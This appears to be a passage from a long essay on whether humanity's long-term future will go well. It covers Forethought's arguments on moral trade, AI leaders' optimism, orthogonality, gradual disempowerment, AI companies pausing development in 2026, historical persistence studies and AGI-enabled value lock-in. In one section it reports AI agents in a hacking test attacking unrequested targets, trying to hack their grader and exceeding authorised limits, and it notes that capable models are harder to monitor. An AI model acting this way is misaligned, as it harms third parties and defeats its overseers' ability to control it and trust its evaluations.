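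Most legal systems forbid blackmail and threats of violence, but Forethought doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between an unacceptable threat and hard bargaining. It also admits that it has not studied threats closely. Researchers publish little on the subject, partly because explaining how threats work might encourage people to make them.

Concentrated power could destroy the gains from trade in a simpler way, by excluding the people who hold the right view. Suppose one person in a thousand holds it. If a million people share power, about 1,000 of them will hold the right view. If ten people picked at random rule the world, there is only about a 1% chance that any of them will. OscarD pointed out that the average share of power held by people with the right view is the same in both cases. Concentration still causes a loss because these people can achieve a lot through trade with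 a little power, and each further increase in their power adds less.

For example, suppose one person in a thousand is good, and the value of the future equals the square root of the share of power in good hands. If a million people share power equally, the value is about √0.001, or 0.032. If ten people do, there is about a 1% chance that one of them is good and holds a tenth of all power, so the expected value is about 0.01 × √0.1, or 0.003. Concentrating power reduces the expected value by about nine-tenths, even though the rulers are no worse than anyone else. OscarD thinks people who seek power tend to have worse values, so real rulers might well be worse. Moorhouse added that sharing power more widely also gives more people the means to do serious harm.

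Majorities can also prevent trade. If a future majority bans the most valuable experiences, as most rich countries now ban psychedelic drugs, a minority that wants them can't legally buy them. Voters might support such a ban to show loyalty to their own group, without thinking much about its effects.

The timing of a bargain also matters. People today might settle for long, comfortable lives and let others have the distant galaxies. Once they had those lives, they might want the galaxies too, so an early agreement could leave more for everyone else. But it would also commit people before they had done much of the reflection that might improve their values.

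### From under 1% to 5–10%

These arguments made MacAskill more optimistic about the future. In *What We Owe the Future*, he estimated that if humanity survives, the future's expected value is less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then settled on 5–10% after studying them more closely. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely way to get close to the best future is for some people to find the right view and trade with the rest. But their optimism sets aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale, which they call a big caveat.

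The new figure is a personal judgement and could easily be different. Suppose the right view values resources without limit, trade adds little, and half of all altruists hold that view. Under Forethought's guess, the view's supporters would get about 5% of the disputed resources if one person in a hundred is an altruist, but only 0.5% if one in a thousand is. Nobody knows which of these numbers is closer to the truth, or whether either is close.

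The revision still affects what people should work on, because raising the estimate of flourishing from 1% to 7%, for example, makes any given reduction in extinction risk seven times as valuable. MacAskill thinks flourishing remains the larger problem, because at 5–10%, even if humanity survives, it can expect to miss at least nine-tenths of what it could achieve.

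## Would powerful AI bring a good future by itself?

Many people in the AI industry are much more optimistic about the future than MacAskill. They think AI will soon end most disease and poverty, and some write as if a good future will follow from that. It might, if AI made people so rich that they could be generous with almost no sacrifice, or if very intelligent machines worked out what is right and did it. Technology might also follow a path that nobody can change and that happens to lead to a good future.

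### What the optimists wrote

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology has caused. He also calls slowing AI down a form of murder, because AI could save lives. Yet he denies being a utopian, and he urges readers to deliberately become people who can advance technology. So even Andreessen thinks a good future takes effort, but he means almost entirely the effort of building technology. In August 2025 his firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million to spend against stricter AI laws.

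Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that intelligence and energy would become so abundant in the 2030s that people could in theory have anything else they wanted. He included "good governance" as a condition, in brackets. He also said that developers must first solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act reliably on what people really want, and that access to superintelligence must then be cheap and widely shared.

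By November 2026 Altman sounded more worried. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, thought this read like satire, since Altman runs one of the companies setting the pace of AI development.

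Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote the most careful of the three texts. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect the same help for democracy and peace, because dictators can also use AI for propaganda and surveillance. He says it is up to people to push for a good outcome. Near the end, though, he offers a modest version of the old belief that history tends towards justice. He suggests that simple intuitions about fairness and cooperation tend to lead towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could get humanity there sooner.

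His next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out in January 2026 and was mostly about danger. Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Quartz quotes Amodei as doubting that our social and political systems "possess the maturity to wield" the power they are about to receive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of those systems to that of Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

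### Does abundance make people generous?

People who keep getting richer gain less and less from spending on themselves. A tenth bedroom, for example, adds less to its owner's life than the first. The value of helping others doesn't shrink in the same way, because the thousandth child saved from malaria matters as much as the first. Forethought expects that AI could make the people who run society millions or even billions of times richer than we are. Even someone who cared only slightly about others might then give nearly everything away.

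Suppose a woman gets ln *c* units of satisfaction from spending *c* dollars on herself and *w* units from each dollar she gives away. Her last dollar of personal spending is worth 1/*c* to her, so she spends on herself until 1/*c* = *w* and gives away the rest. If *w* is one ten-millionth, she keeps the first $10 million. With a fortune of $11 million she gives away about 9%, and with $1 billion she gives away 99%.

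Now suppose she also wants something, such as land, on which each dollar she spends is worth *v* units however much she already has. Once she is rich, all her spare money goes to whichever of *v* and *w* is larger. If *v* is even slightly larger, she gives nothing, however much richer she gets. Forethought suggests that some people might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. Very rich people would therefore spend their extra money on whichever desire is hardest to satisfy, which may not be an altruistic one.

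Forethought tests the argument on today's billionaires. They own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, and

50 / 800 = 6.25%,

so Forethought's "around 6%" is right. The wealth figure agrees with *Forbes* magazine's count for 2025. The figure for gifts is harder to check, but the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* counted about $16 billion from the 50 largest American donors in 2024, so $50 billion worldwide is plausible. The return matters a good deal. At 3% the billionaires would be giving away about 10% of their income, and at 7% about 4.5%.

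To tell whether wealth makes people generous, we also need to know what everyone else gives. Giving USA, an annual report on American charity, estimates that individuals gave about $392 billion in 2024. American households owned roughly $170 trillion, so they gave away about 0.23% of their wealth, while the billionaires gave 0.31% of theirs. The billionaires look more generous when we compare giving with income, since Americans give only about 2% of what they earn, but the billionaires' income here is an assumption. Either way, people with thousands of times the usual wealth give away far less than the 99% in the example.

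Some billionaires may be waiting to give. More than 240 rich people and couples have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Annual giving figures miss these later gifts, so they are fairly weak evidence against the abundance argument. Forethought expects people to spend a growing share of resources altruistically, but doubts that this will become the largest share or that the money will go to the right causes. Still, even 6% of an enormous fortune could pay for a lot of help where help is cheap.

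### Are more intelligent systems more moral?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the standard argument against relying on intelligent machines to be good. Its orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. For example, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could learn more chemistry or psychology, which would make it better at making paperclips or at persuading people to supply the wire. It would have no reason to give up its goal, since doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

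The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely it is. AI systems might be kind because their makers trained them well, or because they learned from human writing. But if Bostrom is right, we can't infer from a system's cleverness that it is kind.

Some moral realists disagree. In *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), Peter Singer suggested that if good reasoners are better at taking an impartial view, superintelligent beings might do the most good they can "without any special effort on our part". For this to happen, moral truths must exist, a sufficiently intelligent system must discover them, and it must then act on them. Someone who gives each of these three steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 34%.

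The hardest step to defend is that a machine would act on the moral truth. This follows if internalists are right that moral beliefs always motivate, and if that motivation outweighs the machine's other goals. But a machine might understand what people mean by "wrong" and use this knowledge only to predict them, as a con man does. A realist could reply that such a machine isn't truly intelligent, because it ignores the best reasons for acting. This reply saves the claim by redefining "intelligent", but engineers could still build a machine that outwits everyone without being intelligent in this fuller sense.

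The behaviour of recent AI systems offers limited evidence on this question. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in. The agents cooperated very well with each other, but this did not benefit the company they were attacking. This is also a problem for Millidge's argument that competition can produce cooperation, because a group whose members are loyal to each other can still harm everyone else.

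Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

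Developers report that each new model needs more supervision, but it should need less if greater intelligence reliably made systems more moral. These reports are a biased sample, because companies have no reason to announce that their agents behaved well. Staying within authorised limits is also different from being moral, since a very moral agent might refuse a wicked order. But nobody has suggested that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so for moral reasons, and they behaved as one might expect of systems trained to get high scores.

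A moral realist can still say that today's systems are not intelligent enough to see moral truth. That may be true, but it would offer little reassurance if systems became dangerous before they became intelligent enough to see it.

### Is the path already fixed?

Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), argue that nobody can prevent this. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it. In their view, someone will build AI that replaces workers because it will be far more useful than AI that merely helps them, so people can choose only whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it.

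Their main evidence is that inventors keep having the same idea at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Whole societies converge too. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet when they met in 1519 both had irrigation, money, tax officials and professional armies.

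Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have restricted nuclear power, but they say this was easy because coal and gas can replace it. They say states built nuclear weapons because nothing else could replace those. They treat human cloning, which no country has pursued, as a weak counterexample because a country would have to wait decades for any advantage from it.

Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He observes that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, though they could have made handcarts. The Incas loaded llamas but didn't hitch them to carts. The Romans had an extremely durable concrete that later builders lost for centuries. These cases refute the claim that societies always adopt the best available technology, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that societies can't safely refuse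 a decisive one. The Aztecs had no steel weapons or horses, and they soon fell to invaders who had both, though smallpox and the invaders' local allies also contributed greatly to their defeat.

Drago's better objection to the narrower claim is that no history could count against it. If people develop a technology, Barnett and colleagues can call it decisive, and if people don't, they can say that its advantages were too small or too slow. His favourite counterexample is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. He says renewables now supply close to half of the world's electricity. The true figure is nearer a third, and "close to half" fits their share of generating capacity. The example is still good, because subsidies changed which technology was cheapest, so people partly determined which one was easiest to adopt.

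Even nuclear weapons fit the stream metaphor less well than Barnett and colleagues suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built a few and then dismantled them, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Nobody has abolished nuclear weapons, but treaties, alliances and threats have affected how many countries have them, which matters a great deal.

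Other critics question whether humanity will always be as badly coordinated as it is now. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI researcher Kulveit argues that a civilisation able to act more deliberately could choose its way through the possible technologies, and that humanity has been moving in this direction. *Human agency at stake* describes the further reply that determinism leaves room for historical accidents that send societies down different paths. North and South Korea, for example, developed differently even though they could draw on much the same technology in 1953.

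Full automation could be terrible even if it is inevitable. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a writer who thinks that how a society produces things largely determines what it is like, complains that Barnett and colleagues argue at length that automation will come but barely argue that it will be good. They mention abundance, longer lives and the end of chronic pain, which automation could provide, but they don't explain who would receive them.

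Barnett and colleagues also say that delay would be a mistake because AI could save so many lives. About 62 million people die each year, out of about 8.2 billion. Suppose that AI arriving a year earlier would save every one of them, which is surely too generous. A one-year delay would still save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than

62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76 percentage points.

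This counts only people alive now. Whether a delay would make that much difference depends on how people used the time. Their choices therefore matter even if the technology is certain to arrive.

Drago notes that the Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement. He thinks people who really believed in inevitability wouldn't need to recruit. That is a little unfair, since someone can want to hasten an event that is coming anyway. The advertisement does show that skilled workers are scarce enough to affect the timing. Drago has an interest too, as he wants those workers to build AI that helps people do their jobs.

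### When institutions no longer need people

Barnett and colleagues welcome the end of human labour, but Jan Kulveit and five colleagues treat it as a danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's labour and cooperation. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they make what people want because workers spend those wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A dictator, for example, has to worry that troops will refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

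This could change without anyone planning a coup. A firm replaces some staff with AI because it is cheaper, and its rivals must do the same or lose business. Wages fall as a share of income, so firms respond less to what workers want and more to what owners and other firms want. Governments come to rely on the companies that run the AI. Personal income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of tax revenue in rich countries, and most of this would disappear with the jobs. A state that taxed a few AI companies instead, and used AI police that wouldn't refuse orders, could manage without its citizens' work.

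Each change makes the others harder to resist. People with less money have less political influence, which makes governments less likely to protect their incomes. AI might also produce most of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape what people want. By the time voters noticed they had lost control, they might have little bargaining power left. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave humanity permanently unable to influence its own future, even if no AI system ever rebelled.

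Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system faithful to its user. People could then ask their own systems where events were heading and tell them to protect their interests. This is close to Christiano's idea that people with good values can have AI compete on their behalf. The argument is strong for people who own shares or land, since faithful systems could look after those assets. It is much weaker for people whose only asset was their ability to work, because a faithful system could warn them that they were losing influence but could do little to prevent it.

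Votes might protect her. Rich democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. But pensioners have working relatives who also vote, and the state needs those relatives.

Oil states are a closer comparison, because their governments can fund themselves with oil money instead of taxing workers. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found in 2011 that oil had not made them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appeared after the 1970s, when governments took over oil revenues that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If they are right, AI's effect on democracy could depend on who collects the money from it.

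A country's starting point also matters. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Its government saves much of the oil money in a public fund. A democracy that set up a similar fund for AI wealth might keep serving people it no longer needed. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, fight and run the oil rigs, and no country has yet faced the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which a state no longer needs its people.

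### Can AI companies hold themselves back?

If a good future depends on choices, the companies building AI have to be able to make them. A company that slows down for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, though several companies tried to slow down in 2026.

In September Amodei called for companies to limit how quickly they make AI more capable, for two reasons. The first was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The second was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next version. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with much the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with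 authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month. It said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

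Anthropic made its own plans more precise on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff to security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

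Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was appalled. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability. On that assumption the waiting periods would add up to

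6 × 14 = 84 days.

At 60 to 90 days each, they would total 360 to 540 days, or about a year to a year and a half. That is roughly the extra time Amodei says is needed, so his proposed law is consistent with his argument, but his company's promise falls far short. Both totals probably overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the delay. In October, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic had already told investors about the delay. It also released new models in September and November. Outside evaluation might eventually reduce the need for trust, since Anthropic agreed in October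 to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can help safety as well as hurt it. When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that this only works if Anthropic stays near the front, which also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. Both effects could be real. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and we can learn little from it about practices that make a company lose its lead.

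The 2026 pauses show that competitors can hold back for weeks, sometimes to their own disadvantage, without a law requiring it. That is more restraint than Mechanize's stream or the fish farms would lead us to expect. But a short delay may also suit a company that has just had an embarrassing accident or wants to protect its models from theft. No leading company has tried holding back for a year while a rival carries on, which would be a much harder test.

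Agreements could make it easier. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement for the companies to police themselves. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. OpenAI now wants the companies to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed inspectors could block a model's training or release.

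Governments have been less willing than the companies to slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may help each learn of the other's accidents but doesn't require either to slow down.

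## Can deliberate effort change the long run?

Changing what the world will be like in a million years is much harder than holding back for a few weeks, as AI companies managed to do in 2026. People who doubt that anyone can do it usually give one of two reasons. One is that later events undo earlier efforts, as new rulers repeal old laws and new generations forget why anyone wanted them. The other is that structural forces such as geography, technology and competition decide the outcome whatever people try to do.

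Those who believe in washing out often make an exception for extinction, since an extinct species can't recover. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, questions this exception. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of space at around 50%. On these figures, it would stay empty only about a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). Preventing extinction would therefore mostly change who lives here, so anyone who thinks preventing it matters enormously must expect one civilisation to be better than another far into the future. It is fair to expect this consistency, but the argument doesn't show that a smaller change, such as a better law, would last.

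### Do the effects of past events last?

Economists have looked for very old events that still affect how people think. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested the economist Ester Boserup's idea that plough farming shaped beliefs about gender roles. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is harder to combine with looking after children, so men worked in the fields and women at home where farmers used ploughs. People came to see this as natural.

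Alesina and colleagues matched 7,612 languages to records of how 1,265 ethnic groups traditionally farmed, then estimated what share of each country's people descend from plough users. Across 177 countries, an average of 51% of women are in the labour force. The estimated rate is about 15 percentage points lower in a country where everyone descends from plough users than in one where no one does, or about 12 points lower after adjusting for national income.

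The plough might have led to laws that still keep women at home, so Alesina and colleagues also studied children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who live under the same laws as their neighbours. Those whose ancestors used the plough still held less equal views about gender roles. *Immigrants and Gender Roles* (2015) likewise finds that customs in the country of origin affect immigrants' daughters, but also that immigrants assimilate considerably. Alesina and colleagues add in Naked Capitalism's *Modern gender roles and ancient farming* (2011) that shocks such as large wars can change a culture very quickly.

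In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) asked whether the slave trade still makes people less trusting. By the end of the trade, many captives had been betrayed by people they knew. A missionary interviewed 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone in the 1840s, and almost 20% said relatives or friends had sold them. Nunn and Wantchekon compared about 20,000 Africans' answers to a 2005 survey with estimates of how many people slavers took from each of 185 ethnic groups. When a group's losses were one standard deviation higher, its members' trust in relatives, neighbours and others was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower.

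Less trusting groups may have sold more slaves in the first place. To check this, Nunn and Wantchekon used distance from the coast, which affected how many people slavers took. Africans whose ancestors lived further inland are more trusting today, but no such pattern appears in Asia or Europe. Still, losses to the slave trade explain only about 1% of the differences in how much people trust their neighbours.

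### Kelly's criticism

The economist Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that the results of studies like these are often much less certain than they look. Neighbouring places tend to be similar in many ways, including religion, climate and wealth. If a researcher treats each place as independent evidence, two unrelated things that vary smoothly across a map can seem strongly linked. Kelly replaced the historical cause in 27 published studies with random noise that was similar in neighbouring places. In many of them, the noise predicted the modern outcome at least as well as the real history did.

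The plough study shows how much this could matter. Its 15-point gap is about 4.5 times its standard error, which would be very unlikely by chance. But plough use hardly varies within Europe or within sub-Saharan Africa. If the 177 countries formed 20 groups of near-identical neighbours, the true standard error would be about √(177/20) ≈ 3 times as large. The gap would then be only 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

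Both studies contain partial replies. Nunn and Wantchekon recalculated their standard errors to allow for similarities between people living within five degrees (roughly 550 kilometres) of each other, and the errors barely changed. Similarities over longer distances could still mislead them. Alesina and colleagues found the same pattern among ethnic groups within a single district, so differences between continents can't explain it. The immigrants they studied also no longer live beside their ancestors' neighbours, though families from the same part of the world share much more than a history of ploughing.

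Testing a result on new data may be more demanding than reanalyzing the old data with new statistics. Zanella (2025) reproduced Nunn and Wantchekon's original results exactly but could not reproduce some of the central ones with later rounds of the survey. Journals are also less likely to publish a study that finds an old event left no trace. I think some effects last for centuries, but the published studies probably exaggerate how common and how large they are.

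### Lasting on purpose

Even if both studies are right, neither shows that people can choose what lasts. People didn't adopt the plough to keep women at home. Alesina and colleagues found that it spread where the land suited wheat, barley and rye, and much less where it suited millet and sorghum. Their result is evidence against washing out, but it supports the other objection, because soil and climate influenced what people later believed about women.

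Deliberate attempts to change the long run have a mixed record. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England burned Protestants to restore Catholicism, but within a few years her sister Elizabeth had outlawed the Catholic Mass.

East Germany's rulers controlled schools and newspapers for 45 years, and East Germans came to favour a larger role for government. But a study that Nunn and Wantchekon cite estimates that this difference from West Germans would disappear within 20 to 40 years of reunification. MacAskill's best example of success is the American constitution, which has helped preserve liberal values for over two centuries. It also protected slavery at first, so later Americans had to undo part of what the founders had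 meant to last.

An effort whose influence fades slowly could still matter if something later makes values permanent. If an influence halves every century, only about a millionth of it is left after 2,000 years. But if there is a 10% chance each century that whatever values people then hold will lock in, about 9% of the original influence becomes permanent on average. If the chance is 1% per century, only about 1% does. The case for trying to change the long run therefore depends heavily on whether lock-in is possible and how soon it might happen.

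### How AGI could make values last

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Values change today partly because people die, their children disagree with them, and written rules leave unclear what their writers would have wanted in new situations. A stored mind could answer such questions. If AI systems also did the work of officials and soldiers, an institution would no longer need to rely on people with goals of their own.

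Exact copying makes this possible. Imagine that each bit of a stored mind has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and that a machine keeps nine copies, compares them every year and restores whatever the majority contain. A mistake lasts only if at least five copies of the same bit flip in the same year, which has a probability of about

126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁸.

A mind of 10¹⁵ bits could then last a billion years with only about a one-in-8,000 chance of even one lasting error. This assumes the copies fail independently, so they would have to be far enough apart that no one disaster could destroy most of them.

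A system's goals may change as it learns about the world, even if its bits are copied perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping the original in storage and starting a fresh copy for each hard decision. The institution could brief several copies in different ways and have them debate the decision. MacAskill compares consulting the original to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant. The institution could also reset its ordinary workers often, and take a majority vote among many systems so that random changes cancel out.

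Forethought adds that people might stop dying of old age, so the same leaders could stay in power indefinitely. They might also design their successors, whether digital or biological, to agree with them. A dictator whose subjects had all been made to love him would have little need to suppress dissent. A zealot might even alter his own mind so that no evidence could weaken his faith.

None of this has to be in place from the beginning. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it has a 12% chance of surviving twenty of them (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Since each stage is twice as long as the one before, twenty stages last about 10 million years. This calculation assumes that the chance stays at 90% as the stages get longer, which is difficult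 to defend because no government in history has come close to achieving it.

### What could still break lock-in?

Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that someone solves the alignment problem, which nobody has done yet. If nobody does, they think AI systems with other goals may end up in charge. The institution must also be strong enough to stop rivals from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for other stars. Even then, it could meet more powerful aliens, and it would eventually run out of usable energy.

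In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson argues that "forever" is the wrong word for how long values could be locked in, because he expects expanding alien civilisations to reach us in roughly a billion years. That is true, but a billion years of bad government would still do serious harm.

A reader commenting on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* objects that settlements around different stars could not communicate often enough to stay alike. Infrequent communication was a problem for old empires, but it would matter less to settlements that each carried an exact copy of the same founding mind, because they could check themselves against that copy without sending a message home.

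Mistakes in reasoning would be harder to guard against. A commenter on *AGI and lock-in* imagines a civilisation that has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument that a new kind of mind produces twice as much pleasure. The argument is wrong, but majority voting doesn't catch the error because all the civilisation's AI systems share the flaw that makes it convincing. They approve it unanimously and start filling space with something worthless.

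An institution could avoid such arguments by banning philosophy, or by also halting technology and most other change. But a society that stopped inventing things might never leave the Earth, and would then end when the Earth does. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a society that kept thinking might reach the same moral conclusions as every other thoughtful society, whatever values it began with. In that case, only societies that refused to think could lock in different values.

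### Postponing decisions

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) starts with proposals for delay. MacAskill wants countries to put off dividing up space and to give any major new law or institution an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson similarly thought every law should lapse after 19 years, because he believed the Earth belongs to the living. MacAskill warns that he has not examined his proposals deeply and that many may be misguided or even harmful.

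Some evidence suggests that temporary agreements can work. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set aside rival claims to territory and has held for over sixty years, though mining Antarctica would hardly have been profitable.

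Space may be a much stronger temptation. The Sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so the first country to collect a large part of it could outgrow all the others without going to war.

An expiry date also does little if renewal becomes a habit. Britain brought back income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure. The tax is still set to expire every April, and Parliament renews it each year.

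### Keeping power dispersed

MacAskill's second aim is to prevent anyone from using AI to seize power. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and armies could buy their systems from several companies. Democracies other than the United States could make more of the advanced chips that AI needs, which would give them bargaining power.

The historical evidence is stronger for the general idea than for these particular measures. The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. An AI system that could refuse such an order would preserve this safeguard, but nobody knows how to prove that a system has no hidden loyalty to one person.

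Dispersing power can also conflict with slowing AI down. MacAskill suggests that a country or alliance well ahead of its rivals could develop AI slowly without falling behind, but he admits that such a lead increases the risk of autocracy. Having several equal powers would reduce that risk but make an AI race more likely.

### Viatopia and moral debate

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) gives these proposals a common goal. MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean an intermediate stage in which a society is on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He thinks people can identify a good position to steer from before they know where to go, just as a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education will help.

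He contrasts this with designing an ideal society, which people have repeatedly got wrong, and with fixing the most urgent problem at each point. He argues that the second approach can't help us decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, knowledge, peaceful cooperation and a very low risk of catastrophe. People in it should also keep many futures open, reflect on their values and hold debates in which better arguments tend to win.

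Viatopia is hard to object to, because the definition already includes being on track for success. To know whether a society is on track, we would need some idea of where it is going. MacAskill's list of arrangements is more useful, but parts of it conflict. He wants to keep options open, and he also wants these arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. A society that made free debate permanent would have locked something in, probably for good reasons, and would have to trust that it had chosen the right rules for debate.

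Some evidence suggests that organised debate can affect what a country does. In 2017, 64% of the members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, a group of randomly chosen citizens who had heard from experts and campaigners, voted to recommend allowing abortion for any reason. The assembly probably helped to bring about a referendum the next year, in which about 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. But we can't conclude from this that the better arguments won, because people who oppose abortion think the country made a terrible mistake.

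AI advisers could soon influence far more debates than any assembly. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the character of AI systems will shape how people reflect on big decisions, and that only a few people at each leading company decide that character. This may be the best opportunity for deliberate effort, since persuading a few dozen people is easier than persuading a country. Having so few people decide is also a good reason to worry about who they are.

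### When steering goes wrong

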